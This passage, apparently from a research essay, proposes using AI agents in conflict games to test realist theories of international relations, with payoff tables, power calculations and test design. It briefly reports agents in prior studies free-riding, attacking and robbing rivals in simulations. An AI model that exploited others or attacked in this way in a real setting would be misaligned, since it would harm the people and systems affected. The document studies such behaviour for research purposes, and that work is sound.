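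Letting agents choose their own institution causes a similar problem. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents choose between a group that can punish free-riders and one that can't. According to the summary in *PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026), models trained to reason chose the group without punishment and exploited it, while GPT-4o agents joined the other group and cooperated. The GPT-4o agents might have cooperated even without the threat of punishment. *PAVE* also notes that none of the enforcement studies it reviews withdraws enforcement partway through. Withdrawing it would be valuable because agents held back only by fear of punishment should start attacking soon after the enforcer leaves, whereas a shared norm might outlast enforcement.

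*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) added a dominant agent to groups that share a resource, which cut the groups' survival rate by an average of 64.9% across eleven models. The dominant agent had privileges over turn order and how much it could take, but the simulation had no sanctions, so it did not test enforcement. To isolate the effect of enforcement, an experimenter should compare a program that punishes attackers with an equally visible one that only records attacks. Without this comparison, the experimenter could not tell whether agents were responding to punishment or just to the presence of an authority, much as the models in Chupilkin's war game seemed to respond to the mention of a message channel.

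The institutionalist prediction also has some support. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) found that groups of language models sharing a resource collapsed quickly when both imitation and group norms were removed. If norms can replace an enforcer, an experiment that prevents agents from forming norms is biased towards realism. One version of the test should therefore let agents talk and keep shared records.

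Economists have run relevant experiments with people. Duffy and Kim (2003), in *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, tested a theory of when anarchy is stable and when a "government agent" can make everyone better off. Bruner and Oxoby, in *Appropriation Through Conflict*, crossed two levels of property rights with two levels of technology, and every participant played all four combinations. Campos-Ortiz, Putterman and colleagues (2012), in *Security of Property as a Public Good*, ran an experiment in five countries and found that security of property depended both on the institutions in the experiment and on where the participants came from. An experiment with AI agents should also be able to detect both kinds of effect, using different models in place of different countries.

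### A worked design

*Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) provides a useful template. Four buyers and four sellers traded under five sets of rules, with the same private values and costs each time. Chupilkin calculated the best possible outcome beforehand (three trades, with a total gain of 120) and didn't tell the agents. They achieved 88.6% of that gain when a central market matched their bids, and 56.4% when they haggled in random pairs.

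An experiment on conflict could change the rules in the same way. In the following game, with invented numbers, two agents meet once at the start of a match that can last 100 rounds. An agent scores one point for every round it remains in play and nothing for anything else. Two agents that trade both have enough supplies for the whole match, so neither needs to rob the other. The agents choose at the same time from four options:

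- *Trade* costs nothing but leaves the agent exposed.
- *Attack* uses up 10 rounds of supplies. An attack on a trading agent succeeds 90% of the time, and otherwise the attacker is the one eliminated. If both attack, each has an even chance.
- *Guard* uses up 30 rounds of supplies, and the agent then survives an attack 80% of the time.
- *Leave* takes the agent to a safe place where its supplies last 60 rounds.

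| Own choice | Expected rounds if the rival trades | Expected rounds if the rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | 100 | 10 |
| Attack | 81 | 45 |
| Guard | 70 | 56 |
| Leave | 60 | 60 |

Suppose an agent believes its rival will either attack or trade. If it thinks the chance of attack is below 35%, its best choice is to trade. Between 35% and 50%, its best choice is to attack, between 50% and 71% it is to guard, and above 71% it is to leave. Because agents can respond to fear peacefully by guarding or leaving, a lack of alternatives can't explain an attack.

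The table describes a world with no enforcer, permanent elimination and a strong first-strike advantage. Changing any one of these removes the reason to attack:

| Single change | Attack a trading rival | Trade when attacked | Both attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| An enforcer eliminates 9 in 10 surviving attackers | 8 | 10 | 4.5 |
| The loser returns after 20 rounds | 88 | 82 | 80 |
| A surprise attack succeeds only half the time | 45 | 50 | 45 |

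In each row, trading is better than attacking whatever the rival does, since two traders still get 100 each. The same is true when more than one rule changes. With two levels for each of the three rules, there are eight versions of the game, and attacking can make sense in only one of them. (The second row depends on the length of the absence. If it exceeded 25 rounds, attacking would become a better reply to an attack than trading.)

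Even in the dangerous version, everyone trading is an equilibrium, because an agent that expects the others to trade does best by trading too. Game theory alone therefore doesn't predict war here. Realists have to predict that agents will often fail to reach the peaceful equilibrium, and the experiment could show that prediction to be wrong.

Unfamiliar partners make the test harder and more relevant. Half of the matches could pair an agent with a copy of itself and half with an agent it has never met, preferably from another developer. The experimenter could also replace one partner in five with a simple program that always attacks, and tell the agents so. These programs alone would be too few to justify attacking. An agent should attack only if it also expects at least 19% of the remaining partners to attack, which brings the total share of attackers above 35%. Widespread attacks would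 then show that agents expect attacks from each other and not only from the programs.

Two more versions would test the remaining predictions. The first would test the effect of readable intentions by repeating the dangerous version with a label showing whether each partner is a programmed attacker. The label should not indicate strength, since knowing that a rival is weak could encourage attack. The second would test for alliances, using at least four agents, one of them stronger than the rest, and giving bystanders a way to support either side in a fight. When the strongest agent is fighting, a bystander choosing sides at random would oppose it half the time, so evidence of balancing would require a higher rate.

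The instructions should give the options neutral names, list them in random order, and avoid words such as "enemy" and "survival instinct". Akkil and colleagues say they gave their agents tools for theft and violence "to create genuine moral dilemmas". Such dilemmas may produce revealing stories, but agents facing them aren't responding only to incentives. Repeating the experiment with a second neutral wording would show how much the first wording affected the results. The experimenter should also check that agents are equally likely to suspect they are being tested in every version.

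Limiting each match to one decision avoids mistaking the removal of attackers for deterrence. When agents meet repeatedly, an enforcer that eliminates attackers reduces the number of attacks even if it deters nobody. For example, an agent that attacks in 20% of rounds will average two attacks over ten rounds. If an enforcer has a 90% chance of eliminating it after each attack, the average falls to about 0.96, even though the agent is just as likely to attack in any round it plays. A repeated version of the experiment would have to subtract this effect, just as a three-player game has to allow for the extra potential attacker.

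### How many models and training runs

For language models, the unit of analysis should be the model, and for agents trained from scratch it should be the independent training run. If every model plays every version, the number of models needed to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% level is about

7.84 × (σ/δ)²,

where δ is the smallest average effect worth detecting and σ is the standard deviation of the effect across models. The four models in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* give a rough idea of σ. Their responses to the message channel had a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points. To detect an average effect of 15 points, an experimenter would need about 20 models, or 22 after allowing for the fact that σ is itself an estimate. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* used half as many, and most of the other experiments used far fewer.

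With 20 matches in each version, the difference between two versions for one model has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points. With 100 matches, it falls to about 7. Running more than that would add little, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from differences between models. The full experiment would take 17,600 matches, which is feasible because each match needs only one decision from each agent. Finding 22 sufficiently different models is harder. Models from one developer share data and training methods, so they provide less information than the same number from different developers.

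Trained agents are easier to produce in large numbers. Each run produces an agent for only one version of the game, so the experiment compares separate groups and needs about twice as many units in each. With the same σ and δ, that means 40 runs per version, or 320 in total, which is feasible with small networks like those in Gathering.

The experimenter should register the analysis before collecting any data. The main prediction is that unprovoked attacks will be at least 15 percentage points more common in the dangerous version than in each of the three versions that differ from it by one rule. Guarding needs a separate prediction, because agents may respond to danger by guarding without attacking.

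### A ladder of capability

Researchers can repeat the experiment on a series of increasingly capable systems, since they can't test systems that don't exist yet. The series might start with a small network without memory, then move to agents with memory that have trained against varied partners, and then to several generations of language models from one developer. Giving a single model different amounts of time to reason would also help, since this changes its capability without changing the developer or the training data.

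The experiment should check whether each effect has the same direction across models. In Chupilkin's market results, all four models earned less by haggling in pairs than in the central market, by 19 to 41 percentage points. In a continuous auction, where traders arrive one by one, the average was 17 points below the central market, but Claude Sonnet did 18 points better in the auction and Gemini did 65 points worse. The haggling result gives some reason to expect that a fifth model would also earn less by haggling, while the auction average is little help in predicting how a fifth model would do.

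An effect can keep the same direction while shrinking as agents become more capable. If removing the enforcer raised attacks by 30 points among the weakest agents, then by 20, 10 and 3 as capability increased, the effect might disappear in the next generation. *Corrupted by Reasoning* reports a difference between reasoning models and GPT-4o, which suggests that even a preference for or against enforcement could change with capability.

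As agents become more capable, they should stop attacking in the seven versions of the game where attacking never makes sense. If attacks disappeared there but stayed common in the eighth, dangerous version, that would be a good reason to worry about more capable systems in similar situations. If attacks disappeared in all eight, greater capability would seem to help agents reach the peaceful equilibrium. Extrapolating either pattern to more capable systems would still be a guess, partly because future systems may differ from all of today's in some relevant way, such as being able to verify each other's code.

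### Results that would count against realism

Peace in the dangerous version counts against realism only if the agents understood the game. Every agent should answer questions about the rules and play a control version in which attacking a trading partner benefits the attacker more than trading does. An agent that doesn't attack in the control may be unable to exploit an opportunity, or its developers may have trained it never to choose such an option. In either case, its restraint elsewhere is weak evidence about the effects of anarchy.

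Among agents that pass these checks, several results would damage particular versions of realism:

- If removing the enforcer raised neither guarding nor attack, Waltz's claim that anarchy drives even security-seekers to arm would have failed.
- If weak bystanders sided with victims and ignored who was strongest, balance-of-power theory would have failed.
- If a first-strike advantage made no difference, this would count against Jervis.
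- If labels revealing which partners are dangerous made no difference, this would count against Mearsheimer.

Failing to find an effect isn't enough to support any of these conclusions, because a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. The experimenter would need a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude any rise large enough to matter, such as one of more than 5 points. That requires testing more models than detecting a 15-point effect does.

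Other results would show only that the agents had learned badly. The clearest example would be frequent attacks in the versions where trading is always better. Researchers could also freeze the trained agents and train a newcomer against them. If the newcomer does much better by behaving differently, the original agents hadn't found a good strategy, and their attacks aren't evidence that the situation made attacking sensible. Technical settings can produce the same problem in language models. When Dai and colleagues restricted their agents to the most probable responses, the agents did nothing but rob and resist robbery. Someone who saw only those runs might have attributed the robbery to the lack of a sovereign rather than to the restriction on responses.

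Capable models could also understand the rules perfectly and still attack even when attacking harms them, perhaps because they are acting out a warlike character. If some models did this consistently and others never did, that would support the view that character matters most.

### Can a sandbox test a theory about survival?

A critic could call such an experiment irrelevant because nothing real is at stake in the game. Uuk and colleagues doubt that responsible researchers can make tests of the most dangerous behaviour realistic.

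The objection is a strong reason not to use the experiment to predict how often AI systems will fight. It is a weaker reason to reject the experiment as a test of realism, because the game is built to satisfy the theory's premises: the agents score only by surviving, they can eliminate each other, and nobody protects them. If they still don't arm or attack, a realist who says that real stakes would change this has to explain why the same incentives would work only then. One possible explanation is that models respond less to described losses than to real ones.

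The experimenter can check part of this by varying the stakes inside the game, from a 30-round absence to permanent elimination, and seeing whether the effects grow. Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages that gradually increase exposure to real harm, and combining methods whose results can support each other. After the simulation, agents from different companies could manage small amounts of real money, with an arbitrator that enforces contracts in some markets and only records breaches in others. If removing enforcement had the same effect there as in the game, the simulation would deserve more trust. Nobody should extend this series to real attacks on important systems. For the most severe cases, Uuk and colleagues recommend monitoring after deployment and reporting incidents, though they warn that some of the worst incidents may go undetected.

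### Is realism too loose to refute?

Poulshock, who is sympathetic to realism, lists several problems with it. Some predictions of balance-of-power theory don't match the historical evidence, realists have no obvious way of choosing between their competing theories, and the predictions don't follow strictly from basic principles. Researchers can usually make a theory with these problems fit a result they already know.

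In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne counted GPT-5.2's losses as evidence for Mearsheimer's realism. When the same model escalated under a deadline, he concluded that the liberal idealist "has a realist lurking within". Both readings are reasonable, but no behaviour by GPT-5.2 in those games would clearly have counted against realism.

Registering a prediction in advance makes a particular version of realism testable. If a realist has agreed that attacks should rise by at least 15 points in the dangerous version of the experiment, a rise of 2 points is a failure, whatever explanation is offered later. The realist can still keep the wider theory by giving up that version of it, or by denying that the theory applies to software at all. Mearsheimer might well deny that it does, since he wouldn't apply his theory to Al-Qaeda. That position is reasonable, but a realist who takes it can't cite fighting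 between artificial agents as evidence for the theory.
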